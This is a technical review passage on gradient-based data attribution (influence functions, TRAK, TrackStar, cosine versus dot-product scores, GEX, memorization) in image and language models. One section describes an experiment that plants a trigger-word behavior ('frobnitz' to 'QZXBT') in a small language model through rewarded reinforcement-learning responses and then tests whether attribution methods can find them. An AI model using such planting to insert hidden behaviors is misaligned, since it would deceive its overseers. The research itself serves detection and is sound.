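Influence functions and TRAK often place the inverse of a matrix $R$ between the two gradients, where $R$ is the average of $g_jg_j^\top$ over a set of gradients. Along any direction, $R$ gives the average squared component of those gradients. This average is large for a direction that many of them share, so the inverse gives that direction less weight.

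In the example with A, B and S, the two test gradients have average squared components of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. If we ignore the other entries of $R$ and divide each product of components by these values, A's score for the first input rises from 1 to 2, while S's falls from 0.8 to 0.2. With the same weighting, the cosine is 0.82 for A and 0.58 for S, so A now leads under both scores.

This fits the lower global shares of LoGra and TRAK in the music models. In InspireMusic-Base, TRAK's global share fell from 0.042 to 0.022 and then to 0.019 as $\lambda$ decreased from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01. It remained well above the chance level of 0.002 even with the strongest weighting.

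Weighting also improves predictions of what happens after retraining. When Park and colleagues removed the weighting matrix from TRAK, its LDS on a two-class image dataset fell from 0.499 to 0.056. Removing the factor that penalizes confidently predicted examples lowered it only to 0.391. Reducing the weight of directions that many gradients share may not explain the whole drop to 0.056, because the matrix also corrects for parameters whose gradients have very different sizes.

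In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared three methods that all scale gradients to unit length but differ in their curvature weighting. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction or state a certain fact. For test sentences that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the construction or stated the fact. Cosine similarity without curvature weighting was consistently the weakest method. K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts. The test measures whether a method finds the expected sentences, not what effect removing its highest-ranked sentences would have.

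A drawback of computing $R$ from training gradients is that the inverse shrinks directions that are common in the training data, which may not be the ones the test inputs share. A direction that is common to the test inputs but rare in training has a small value in $R$, so the inverse enlarges it.

### TrackStar

This can easily happen when people query a language model about facts, because the queries often follow a template such as "… is located in the following country:". Few training passages contain that wording, but every query does. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* reports that ordinary curvature weighting kept returning passages that mimicked the template. Its method, TrackStar, processes every training and test gradient in four steps:

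1. Divide each entry by the square root of its average squared value, which the optimizer has already estimated during training.
2. Project the result onto 65,536 dimensions.
3. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$.
4. Scale to unit length.

The score is the dot product of the two resulting vectors. To shrink directions common to the queries, TrackStar mixes a matrix from the training gradients with one from the test gradients:

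$$R=\lambda R_{\text{eval}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{train}}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives the test gradients more weight in the mixture. Using $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone would greatly enlarge directions that are rare among the queries, and with few queries the matrix might have no inverse. The researchers chose $\lambda$ so that the mixture shrinks roughly the 1,000 strongest directions in the test gradients. They used 0.90 for a collection of Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for the model's full training data, whose longer passages have larger gradients.

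The tests of the components used a model with 8 billion parameters, 5,415 facts and 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over facts, of 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact. The second measure tests influence more directly. It is the change in the probability of the correct answer after one training step on a single high-ranking sentence, starting from the finished model. The table shows the average change over the top ten sentences, in percentage points.

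| Curvature correction | Unit length | MRR | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.064 | 0.35 |
| None | Yes | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| Optimizer's estimates | Yes | 0.300 | 0.71 |
| $R_{\text{train}}$ | Yes | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| Both | Yes | 0.295 | 0.87 |
| Both, with the mixed matrix (TrackStar) | Yes | 0.365 | 0.90 |

Unit normalization alone raised MRR by 0.20 and nearly doubled the rise in probability. Adding curvature estimates from training raised MRR by no more than 0.034, but $R_{\text{train}}$ added 0.20 points to the rise in probability. The mixed matrix added more to MRR, 0.07, but only 0.03 points to the rise in probability. One possible explanation is that sentences resembling the template make the correct answer somewhat more likely. Ranking them lower would then move sentences that state the fact up the ranking, but wouldn't increase the measured influence much.

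The table has no row for curvature weighting without unit normalization. The closest result is from TRAK, which uses a similar matrix. Standard TRAK, which applies the penalty for confident predictions to whole texts, had an MRR of 0.001. Applying the penalty to individual tokens raised the MRR to 0.122, which is better than no correction but well below the 0.266 from unit normalization alone. Unequal norms seem to have been the larger problem in this setting.

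The difference was even greater when the researchers searched all 365 million passages of the model's training data. The dot product had an MRR of 0.003 and a rise in probability of 0.04 points. It often returned long, irrelevant passages. Unit normalization raised the two scores to 0.252 and 1.95, and the mixed matrix raised them to 0.338 and 2.11. All three versions included the optimizer's correction.

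The researchers were somewhat surprised that normalization and the mixed matrix increased the rise in probability at all. Both corrections demote examples with broad effects, which the one-step test does not penalize. If the original scores had been accurate, demoting their top examples should have reduced the measured influence. The researchers concluded that the corrections also remove noise from the scores.

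Some irrelevant results remained after normalization. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is in English, the third-ranked passage was a website notice repeating that an entry was available only in English and other languages. The researchers suspect that such repetition adds up to a substantial similarity score. Such a passage would plausibly match any query with the answer "English", even with its gradient scaled to unit length.

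### Answer format

Answer format can also give test inputs a common direction. Benchmarks usually ask all their questions in one format, so it is hard to tell whether two examples have similar gradients because they require the same skill or because their answers look alike. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, arithmetic, science and code, and rewrote each set in seven answer formats. The formats fell into three classes: yes/no or true/false answers, a choice of four labeled options, and JSON, a format for structured data.

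For each of the 35 resulting datasets, they computed the gradients of 64 examples, using only the loss on the answer. They left out the vocabulary tables so that shared answer words could not directly create similarity. They then averaged the cosines $\hat c(A,B)$ between examples from two datasets and corrected for noise:

$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}},$$

where $c_A$ is the average cosine between different examples within dataset $A$. If examples have an average cosine of 0.2 within each dataset and 0.08 between them, the corrected value is 0.4. It estimates the cosine between the typical directions of the two datasets, which can be much higher than the cosine between individual examples.

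Datasets with different tasks but the same class of format had a corrected cosine of about 0.4, compared with about 0 for datasets with the same questions but different classes of format. This pattern held in models from four families with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and at checkpoints from early pretraining onward.

Kim and colleagues also examined the data that LESS had selected by cosine for its three target tasks. Single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, as in the original pool. Step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the BBH selection, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the TydiQA selection. Single-letter answers still made up only about 3% of the MMLU selection, up from 0.9% of the pool, but short answers rose from a quarter of the pool to nearly half of the TydiQA selection.

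The scores may still be right despite these results. A training step on a multiple-choice question may well teach the model to answer other questions with a letter, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the right format often improves benchmark results. They object to treating high gradient similarity as evidence of a shared skill. The experiment covered only English question-answering, and JSON was the only format tested in its class.

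The influence of input format would appear in the global part of Han and colleagues' decomposition if all test inputs shared one format, and in the group part if they used several.

### Subtracting the average score

Normalization and subtraction solve different problems. Subtracting a training example's average score over a set of test inputs has the same effect as subtracting the average test gradient $\bar g'$ from each test gradient:

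$$g\cdot g'_t-\frac1T\sum_{s=1}^{T}g\cdot g'_s=g\cdot(g'_t-\bar g').$$

In the example with A, B and S, the test gradients become (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0). S then scores 0 for both inputs, and A ranks first for one input and B for the other.

Subtracting a training example's average score removes shared influence but does not correct for a large gradient norm, so removing both effects requires normalization as well. Suppose an outlier with norm 40 scores +2 for one test input and −2 for another. Its average score is already 0, so subtraction changes nothing, while dividing by the norm reduces the scores to 0.05 and −0.05.

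Subtraction also does not remove directions that test inputs share with opposite signs. If the two test gradients were (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −2), the third component would average to zero, so subtraction would leave it unchanged. S would then score 0.8 for the first input and −0.8 for the second, while A and B would score only 0.5 or −0.5. This would make S the top proponent for the first input and the top opponent for the second. Curvature weighting would shrink the third component because it averages squared values, which do not depend on sign.

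Sindlinger and colleagues used a narrower form of subtraction. They paired each correct test sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and ranked training sentences by the difference between their two scores. The subtraction largely removes the influence of whatever the two test sentences share. For reflexive pronouns like these, and for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negation, the score for the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant training sentences. For the other two constructions and for facts, ranking by the difference and ranking by the correct sentence's score gave fairly similar results. The method requires someone to know which sentence is correct and write a suitable alternative.

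Subtracting a single average also leaves the influence shared within groups. In MusicGen-S, the group share under cosine was about twice the global share. Nearest-neighbor search has a similar problem with hubs, items that appear among the nearest neighbors of many queries. *Localized Centering* (Hara, 2015) found that subtracting the overall average reduces the hubs that arise in high-dimensional data but not those that arise in large collections. Subtracting local averages reduced both kinds.

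The result depends on which test inputs are averaged. A jazz recording might have a high global part if most of the prompts ask for jazz and a high group part if only a few do. TrackStar's matrix involves a similar choice about which directions to shrink, which its developers describe as somewhat subjective. Han and colleagues did not compare removing the segments with the highest specific parts to removing those with the highest original scores. It is therefore unknown which list better identifies the segments that matter most for a single output.

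## What is lost when gradient size is removed

Dividing by the gradient norm makes sense only if the norm doesn't reflect an example's influence, and there is a good case that it does. A plain gradient step on an example with forty times the gradient norm moves the parameters forty times as far and, to first order, changes the loss on every test input in the same proportion. An outlier may therefore top every ranking because training on it changed every prediction more than training on any other example did.

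In least-squares regression, a single bad point can move the fitted line, and therefore its predictions, without limit. The survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd describes this sensitivity with the breakdown point, the share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to push an estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is zero for least squares, and minimizing the median of the squared errors instead of their mean raises it to 50%. If one outlier has moved the whole line, an attribution method that returns that point for every test input is repetitive but accurate.

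Pruthi and colleagues noticed that, in their own method, misclassified training examples kept appearing as strong proponents or opponents of different test inputs. They filtered these out before showing any examples, on the grounds that they did little to distinguish one test input from another, not that their scores were wrong. With the filter on, the top opponents of an encyclopedia article about Manuel Azaña, a Spanish president, were three articles labeled "artist" about people with links to politics, including a poet and a pop singer who were also politicians. A developer can learn something about the data from these results, but the same filter would hide a mislabeled example even when it had caused the error under investigation.

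### What later training undoes

The first-order argument describes a single step, while most users want to know about the finished model. Wang and colleagues give the formula that connects the two. If a step at time $k$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_k g_k$, the part that remains after $T$ steps is approximately

$$-\eta_k\,(I-\eta_{T-1}G_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}G_{k+1})\,g_k,$$

where $G_i$ is an approximation to the Hessian at step $i$. Along a direction with curvature $c$, each later step multiplies the original shift by $1-\eta c$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, only 0.5% of the shift is left after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% is left.

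TracIn and the plain dot product leave out the factors $(1-\eta c)$ by which later training steps shrink an example's effect along a direction with curvature $c$. The influence function includes them, at least near the minimum. If training keeps returning to an example whose gradient stays the same, the remaining shifts add up to $\eta\sum_j(1-\eta c)^j = 1/c$ along each direction, which is the inverse Hessian.

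A model with one parameter $w$ shows how far TracIn can overstate an effect. The model predicts $w$ for 100 identical inputs, of which 99 have a target of 1 and one has a wrong target of 0. The training loss, half the squared error averaged over the examples, is lowest at $w=0.99$. There, the gradient is 0.99 for the mislabeled example and −0.01 for each of the others. If full-batch training continues from this point for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ stays at 0.99 because the gradients cancel. But for a test input with a target of 1, these steps add −0.0099 to the mislabeled example's TracIn score and 0.0001 to each correct example's score. Deleting the mislabeled example would lower the test loss by only 0.00005. The change in its score is about 200 times as large, and another 1,000 steps would double that ratio.

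TracIn still ranks the points correctly in this example, since deleting the mislabeled point changes the test loss about 50 times as much as deleting a correctly labeled one. But it overstates the size of the mislabeled point's effect, because it counts every update from that point and every counteracting update from the others, and deleting the point would eliminate both.

Dividing by the gradient norm does not fix this, because two gradients of equal length can have very different lasting effects if the curvature along them differs.

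Similar examples can also substitute for each other in training, so two copies of an image may both have high scores although removing either one changes almost nothing. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as a weakness of leave-one-out removal, since the copies together are influential. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* criticizes the scores instead, because choosing the examples with the highest individual scores ignores how they interact and counts near-duplicates more than once.

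The experiments address different versions of the claim that large scores are correct. In Pruthi and colleagues' digit classifier, predicted loss changes closely matched actual ones, which supports the claim for single steps. The mathematics also supports it for plain gradient descent. The TrackStar experiments on a much larger language model are harder to reconcile with the single-step claim, because normalization raised the measured effect of one step.

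There is little evidence that gradient size helps predict the effect of removing a single example. In Barshan and colleagues' logistic regression, the influence function's top examples had a slightly larger average effect than those of relative influence, but the difference was within the error. Liu and Yang found documents with large-gradient tokens whose removal barely changed the parameters. Han and colleagues' deletion test on music models shows that broadly influential examples can have real effects as a group, but it provides little evidence about large norms because they traced the broad scores in those models to a shared direction.

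### Small gradients with the right direction

Cosine makes the opposite mistake. Add a training example N = (0.001, 0.0001, 0) to the earlier example with A = (0.2, 0, 0), B = (0, 0.2, 0) and the outlier O = (1, 1, 3). For the test gradient (1, 0, 0), the scores are:

| Training example | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.000 |
| N | 0.001 | 0.995 |
| O | 1 | 0.302 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

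N's cosine is almost as high as A's and far higher than O's. But a training step on A would lower the test loss 200 times as much as a step on N, and a step on O would lower it 1,000 times as much. If A were (0.2, 0.03, 0), its cosine would be 0.989 and N would rank first.

An example can have a tiny gradient at the final checkpoint for two reasons. The model may have learned a great deal from the example early on and fitted it so well that little error remains, or it may have predicted the example correctly from the start because it had already learned what it needed from other data. Removing the low-loss penalty is right only in the first case, but the cosine at the final checkpoint doesn't distinguish the two. Adding up cosines over several checkpoints, as GAS does, doesn't distinguish them either, because an example whose gradient was tiny throughout training can get the same total as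 one that changed the model substantially.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* contains a formula that avoids both mistakes. It measures how much knowing a training example reduces the uncertainty about the model's output on a test input. If $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the gradients of the model's output on the two inputs, the first example chosen is the one with the largest value of

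$$\frac{(\phi'\cdot\phi)^2}{\sigma^2+\lVert\phi\rVert^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the labels. When the noise is large, the ranking is that of the squared dot product. When it is close to zero, the ranking is that of the squared cosine. If the vectors above are output gradients and $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, A scores 0.80, O scores 0.09 and N scores 0.0001, so neither the outlier nor the negligible example gets near the top.

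The result depends on the choice of $\sigma^2$. When $\sigma^2 = 1$, O overtakes A. The score is also always positive, so it does not distinguish proponents from opponents. To speed up search over large databases, the paper approximates the formula by dropping $\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ from the denominator, which restores the advantage of long output gradients.

### Adding scores up

The sum of the dot products $g'\cdot g_i$ over a group is the dot product of $g'$ with the group's total gradient, so it predicts the first-order effect of a training step on the whole group. A cosine is an effect per unit of gradient length, so a sum of cosines doesn't predict the group's effect unless the lengths are also known. In the example above, A and N have a combined dot product of 0.201, compared with 1 for O, but their cosines add up to 1.995, compared with 0.302 for O. Relative influence has the same limitation,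 because its scores are effects per unit of change in the model.

Removing gradient size can raise or lower the LDS, which relies on summed scores. Suppose only 101 examples in a large training set affect a test input. One is an outlier with a dot-product score of 100, the others score 1 each, and all 101 have the same cosine score. If the outlier's real effect is 100 times that of any other example, the dot-product sums correlate perfectly with the retrained models' outputs, while the cosine sums have a correlation of only about 0.20. But if later training has reduced the outlier's effect to that of any other example, the cosine sums correlate perfectly and the dot-product sums have a correlation of about 0.20.

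Wang and colleagues warn that unnormalized scores can therefore also fail on the LDS if one example's large score is out of proportion to its real effect.

Many small gradients can distort the cosine sums as much as one large gradient. If only A and 100 copies of N affected the first test input, and their effects matched their dot products, the cosine sums would have a correlation of about 0.15 with the real outputs. The sums would mostly reflect how many copies of N were in each subset, although all 100 copies together have only half the effect of A.

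Two earlier results with TRAK fit this account. Removing TRAK's penalty on confidently predicted examples lowered the LDS in Park and colleagues' test, but made deleting the top-ranked examples much more effective in Yu and colleagues' test. This may be because only the LDS depends on the relative sizes of the scores. The two tests also used different models and data, so other explanations are possible.

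### Finding bad data

People who clean datasets want to find the examples with large gradients, and ranking by self-influence finds them. In Pruthi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, wrong labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. Correcting the wrong labels near the top of the TracInCP ranking recovered more of the lost accuracy than doing the same with the other methods' rankings.

The network reached 99.6% training accuracy on the altered data, so it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels by the end. TracInCP could still find the mislabeled examples because it used checkpoints from the 30th epoch onward. Mislabeled deer and frogs stood out at the 30th epoch and mislabeled trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

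Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, look for harmful examples by searching for unusual gradients, without a Hessian or a test input. They tried three detectors, two of which flag the longest gradients, measured by the sum of absolute entries (L1) or the usual norm (L2). The third, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the points that become isolated after few splits. It can find gradients that are unusual in direction as well as length.

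Chhabra and colleagues first tested the detectors on 250 points in two interlocking half-moons, 20 of them mislabeled. Both thresholds on gradient length correctly identified 98% of the points as clean or mislabeled, and the isolation forest 96%. But removing the flagged points and retraining a small network lowered its test accuracy from 90% to 87% with the length thresholds and raised it to 96% with the isolation forest. This may be because the few clean points with long gradients lie near the boundary between the classes, where they matter most for training. The test set had only 100 points, so the fall to 87% could be due to chance.

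Gradient length did well on real data. The next table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of the CIFAR image datasets with human labeling errors, after Chhabra and colleagues removed the 5% of images that each method ranked worst.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 90.87 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| TracIn | 91.47 | 83.38 | 60.73 |
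| Longest gradients (L1) | 91.86 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
| Longest gradients (L2) | 92.21 | 82.99 | 61.40 |
| Isolation forest | 91.36 | 83.72 | 60.99 |

Gradient length can be useful for cleaning training data even though it gives no information about any particular prediction. The gains over TracIn are mostly below one percentage point.

### When the gradient understates the size

Kim, Kim and Yang (2023) argue in *GEX* that gradient-based self-influence distorts the size of an example's effect. When they retrained a small network without each example in turn, the distribution of self-influence had two peaks, one for typical examples and one for highly influential ones. The distribution of gradient-based scores had a single peak that combined the two groups.

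The paper's explanation is that these scores are quadratic in the gradient. It proves that the distribution of any such score has a single peak if the gradients follow a normal distribution or a related one with heavier tails. The proof assumes that the gradients of clean and mislabeled examples come from the same distribution. If mislabeled examples typically had much larger gradients, the scores could have two peaks. The evidence for normality is also weak. The paper cites near-zero p-values from a normality test as support, but in the usual tests a low p-value is evidence against normality.

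The proposed remedy, GEX, works well whatever the reason. It trains the finished model a little further and saves several versions. For each version, it records how much the loss on every example has changed. The influence between two examples is the average product of their changes, so an example's self-influence is its average squared change in loss. A memorized wrong label can have a tiny gradient in the finished model, but its loss rises sharply as soon as the parameters move, because nothing else in the data supports that label.

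The table shows how well several scores separated mislabeled from clean images. AUC is the probability that a random mislabeled image ranks above a random clean one. Average precision summarizes the precision-recall curve. Both are given as percentages.

| Score | CIFAR-10, 10% random labels: AUC / precision | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong: AUC / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Final gradients, projected | 62.7 / 17.9 | 56.8 / 45.6 |
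| TracIn | 89.9 / 43.2 | 76.5 / 64.7 |
| EL2N (length of the error vector) | 98.3 / 95.8 | 93.6 / 91.3 |
| GEX with linearized losses | 64.1 / 18.3 | 56.9 / 45.7 |
| GEX | 99.7 / 98.3 | 96.2 / 94.9 |

The fourth row replaces the real change in loss with the change the gradient predicts, and almost all the benefit disappears. The final gradient is evidently a poor measure of how much these examples matter. EL2N measures only the length of the error and still performs well, which shows that a quadratic or single-peaked score is not the whole problem. People normally compute EL2N early in training, before the network has memorized the wrong labels.

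The shape of the score distribution matters more when software has to choose the cutoff. Kim, Kim and Yang let a standard algorithm split each method's scores into two groups, then changed the labels in the higher group. With 10% random labels, test accuracy rose from 90.9% to 93.5% with GEX and to 91.2% with TracIn. EL2N had ranked the images very well, but its ranking was not enough to show where the mislabeled images ended, and accuracy fell to 89.4%.

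### Rare examples worth keeping

A training example can have a large effect without being a bad example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured influence without using gradients. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. To find a training image's influence on a test image, they compared how often networks trained with and without the training image classified the test image correctly. The same comparison on the training image itself gives its memorization score, which is a form of self-influence.

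About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The images with the highest scores were a mixture of unusual images, outliers and wrong labels, so the useful ones may have contributed more to accuracy than the overall drop suggests.

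Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorized training images that helped with a particular test image. They found 1,641 pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of a correct prediction by at least 15 percentage points. With 2,000 networks, the standard error of this rise is at most about 2.4 points, so chance can explain few if any of the pairs. The pairs included 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images were visibly similar.

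These results support both sides of the argument about gradient size. Each of these training images greatly improves the network's accuracy on a rare kind of image, so deleting every image with high self-influence would reduce that accuracy. But each one helps most on just one or two test images that look like it. Ranking it first for hundreds of unrelated test images would be misleading, and cosine similarity could still find it for the ones it helps most.

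Feldman and Zhang also tried to reduce computation by retraining only the last layer on top of fixed features. This method completely failed to detect memorized examples, which suggests that memorization takes place in earlier layers. Scores that use only the last layer of a trained network may miss it for the same reason.

Later evidence on the value of memorization is mixed. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained 100 models to predict sums of digits from data in which 9 was rare. Leaving out an example with a 9 raised the loss on that example by 2.41 on average, with a maximum of 80.38. The models depended strongly on a few rare examples, though these figures are for the loss on the left-out examples and not on new ones.

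*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) discouraged memorization during training instead of removing data. Becker and colleagues gave every image an extra random label and penalized the network if its internal features made that label predictable. This lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 but raised it by 1.5 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet result does not contradict Feldman and Zhang's, because the network still saw every image and could learn whatever that image shared with others. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorization helps most when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds of input.

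A single score is usually not enough to tell a rare example from a faulty one. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes lower variation between models as one possible sign that an example is rare but valid rather than an outlier.

### Choosing a score for the purpose

Gradient direction matters most when explaining one prediction, because the user wants training examples related to that particular input. Gradient cosine or relative influence is therefore the better choice. However, these measures can return an example like N, which matches the input but barely changed the model. Showing the gradient norm next to each result would expose such examples with little extra work. *Select or Project?* stores separate dot products for each part of the network and combines them into a cosine for any selection of parts. The norms come from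 the same kind of sum, so a user can keep both the cosine and the norm.

Data cleaning relies on gradient size to flag examples, so gradient cosine, which removes it, is unsuitable. Self-influence summed over several checkpoints, EL2N from early in training, and GEX are all suitable. Someone should look at the flagged examples before deleting them, since some will be rare and valuable.

Predicting the result of retraining also requires gradient size, correctly scaled. Cosine similarity discards size, so it can suggest which examples to remove but cannot predict how much the loss will change. An influence function with an accurate inverse Hessian, averaged over several trained models, is the natural choice for that prediction because it accounts for much of how the other training examples offset an example's effect.

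Removing gradient size makes it harder to assign credit. If attribution scores determine payments, their totals have to make sense, and cosine would let an owner multiply a payment by submitting copies. In the earlier one-weight model, 150 identical examples would have a total cosine of 150, compared with 1 for a single example. The errors on the 150 copies add up to only 0.99, compared with 0.5 for one, because each copy reduces the error on the others. Information gain also grows much more slowly than the number of copies. For an output gradient of length 1 that points exactly along the test gradient, with a noise variance of 1, it is 0.35 nats (a unit of information) for one copy and 2.5 for 150. A mislabeled example's surprising label doesn't increase its information gain either. But information gain has no sign, so payments based on it would reward harmful examples as well as helpful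 ones.

In TracIn's exact form, the scores add up to the total fall in the test loss, which is useful for dividing payments. But TracIn kept adding to scores during the 1,000 idle steps, so payments would depend on how long training continued after the model had stopped improving. It seems safer to treat each owner's data as a single group, score it without normalization, and check the largest claims by removing the group and retraining. Even an accurate score would not settle whether a recording that helps every output a little should receive part of every payment.

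## Dot product and cosine compared in language models

How much normalization matters depends on how much information gradient size adds to gradient direction in a given dataset. One way to test this is to rank the same training examples by dot product, by cosine and by gradient norm alone, then compare the results. Such comparisons in several language-model experiments from 2026 led to different conclusions.

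### A planted behavior in reinforcement learning

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Amit Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". A short supervised phase with ten examples introduced the link. Reinforcement learning then ran for 1,000 steps, with four responses to each of four prompts per step. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses could earn a large bonus by containing "QZXBT". About 9% of all responses earned it, and the attribution methods had to find them.

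In three earlier runs with a similar setup, deleting such responses and retraining reduced how often the model said "QZXBT" on 20 test prompts by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Deleting the same number of other responses did not change this rate.

Each method selected as many responses as had earned the bonus. The table shows the share of these selections that were correct.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
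|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Dot product | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Version of TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient norm only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Although cosine scored more than four times the chance level, the norm-only control, which uses no information about "QZXBT", beat every other method in two of the three runs.

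Gradients tend to be larger at the planted steps because of how the training method, GRPO, uses rewards. It takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for all responses to the same prompt, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose all four responses to a prompt contain "QZXBT" and are otherwise equally good. Without a bonus, their rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. If two of them get the bonus, those two get a value of +1 and the other two get −1, so all four contribute. A step with more such groups tends to have a larger gradient.

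A large gradient in this experiment shows that a step changed the model, but not what the model learned. Ranking by norm alone would give the same order for any behavior someone wanted to trace.

All 16 responses in a step shared one gradient in this test, so a method could find the right steps but not the right responses within them. Even picking responses at random from the early steps would have scored 0.43 to 0.47, higher than any method in the table. When Nautiyal compared the methods on those steps alone, all of them scored within about 0.03 of chance.

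The exact tie between cosine and dot product may also come from how the test was designed. Dividing by the norm never changes a score's sign, and each method selected about 90 steps. If fewer steps than that had positive scores, both methods would select all of them and fill the remaining places with zero-gradient steps, which score zero under both methods. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the norms were similar.

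Nautiyal then scored individual responses. The training logs did not include the text of the original responses, so this test used new ones from a checkpoint at step 100. It measured how often a response with "QZXBT" ranked above one without it from the same group, where chance is 0.5. By step 100, 82% to 93% of responses contained the word, so the model gave a low probability to a response without it. Ranking by average token probability alone scored 0.724 in the third run, compared with 0.721 for gradient norm and 0.669 for cosine after subtracting each group's average gradient.

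The next table shows the scores after a correction for this effect, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Cosine | Gradient norm only |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) |
| Run 2 | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) |
| Run 3 | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

The norm did better in two runs and the cosine in one. Even within a run, the outcome depended on the sample. In run 2, the cosine's score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is close to chance, on a second set of responses from the same checkpoint.

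Gradient direction was more reliable for single tokens. The gradient of the "QZXBT" token had cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with a target gradient that Nautiyal built from the word's occurrences in real responses. The cosines were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 when Nautiyal built the target by placing the word at the start of a reply. The gradient of a long response obscures this direction, as happened with Yu and colleagues' documents.

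This small study used one model, one planted word and three training runs. The link between size and the planted steps depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so it may not hold for other training methods.

### Choosing reasoning data by direction and size

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DeGMatch*, treated gradient size as a matter of degree. They wanted to select training data that would improve a model on one kind of problem, from a pool of 93,733 mathematics problems with worked solutions averaging about 6,000 tokens. For each target, such as the American contest AIME, they had 50 reference problems with solutions.

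They first kept the 30,000 problems whose wording was closest to the references. For these, they computed the gradient of each solution, subtracted the average gradient, and removed the 50 directions along which the gradients varied most. The final score is

$$d\,m^{\gamma}.$$

Here $d$ is the solution's average cosine with the five reference gradients that match it best. The magnitude $m$ is the length of the solution's gradient after projection onto the span of the reference gradients. The power $\gamma$ controls how much magnitude counts. The standard version uses $\gamma = 1$, and setting $\gamma = 0$ leaves only direction.

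For each version, Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the 3,000 highest-scoring solutions. The table shows each model's average accuracy on three years of AIME problems.

| Selection | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random, from the whole pool | 30.0 |
| Magnitude only | 32.8 |
| Direction only ($\gamma=0$) | 34.4 |
| $\gamma=1/2$ | 33.5 |
| $\gamma=1$ | 34.8 |
| $\gamma=2$ | 34.6 |

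Among the gradient-based selections, the standard version did best and magnitude alone did worst, but the differences are too small to rank them. Accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with the power.

Two other versions in the paper show how noisy the comparison is. One divides the standard score by the square root of the solution's length. The other removes the statistical relationship between magnitude and length, which amounts to dividing by the length to the power 0.54. The two formulas must rank the solutions almost identically, yet the models trained on their selections scored 32.1% and 34.6%. That gap is larger than the one between magnitude alone and the standard version. Lee and colleagues trained only one model per selection, so chance could explain all the differences between the powers.

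Magnitude alone is also not a true norm-only control, because it measures only the part of the gradient that lies in the target's directions. A solution with a large gradient at right angles to all the references would have a magnitude of zero.

Total gradient norms varied only modestly in this pool. The 10,000 longest solutions had a typical norm of 42, compared with 31 for the whole pool, perhaps because the model predicted long texts less well. Kim and colleagues likewise describe cosine in LESS as a way to keep long answers from dominating, but in the instruction data that LESS used, short answers had the larger gradients. The direction of a length bias evidently has to be measured for each dataset.

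### Repeated lists without large norms

Lee and colleagues also ranked the solutions by the cosine of their original gradients, for five mathematics targets. The five lists of 1,000 solutions contained only 1,317 distinct solutions, and 54% of these were on all five lists. After the researchers subtracted the average gradient and removed the 50 strongest directions, the lists contained 2,950 distinct solutions, and only 2.4% were on all five.

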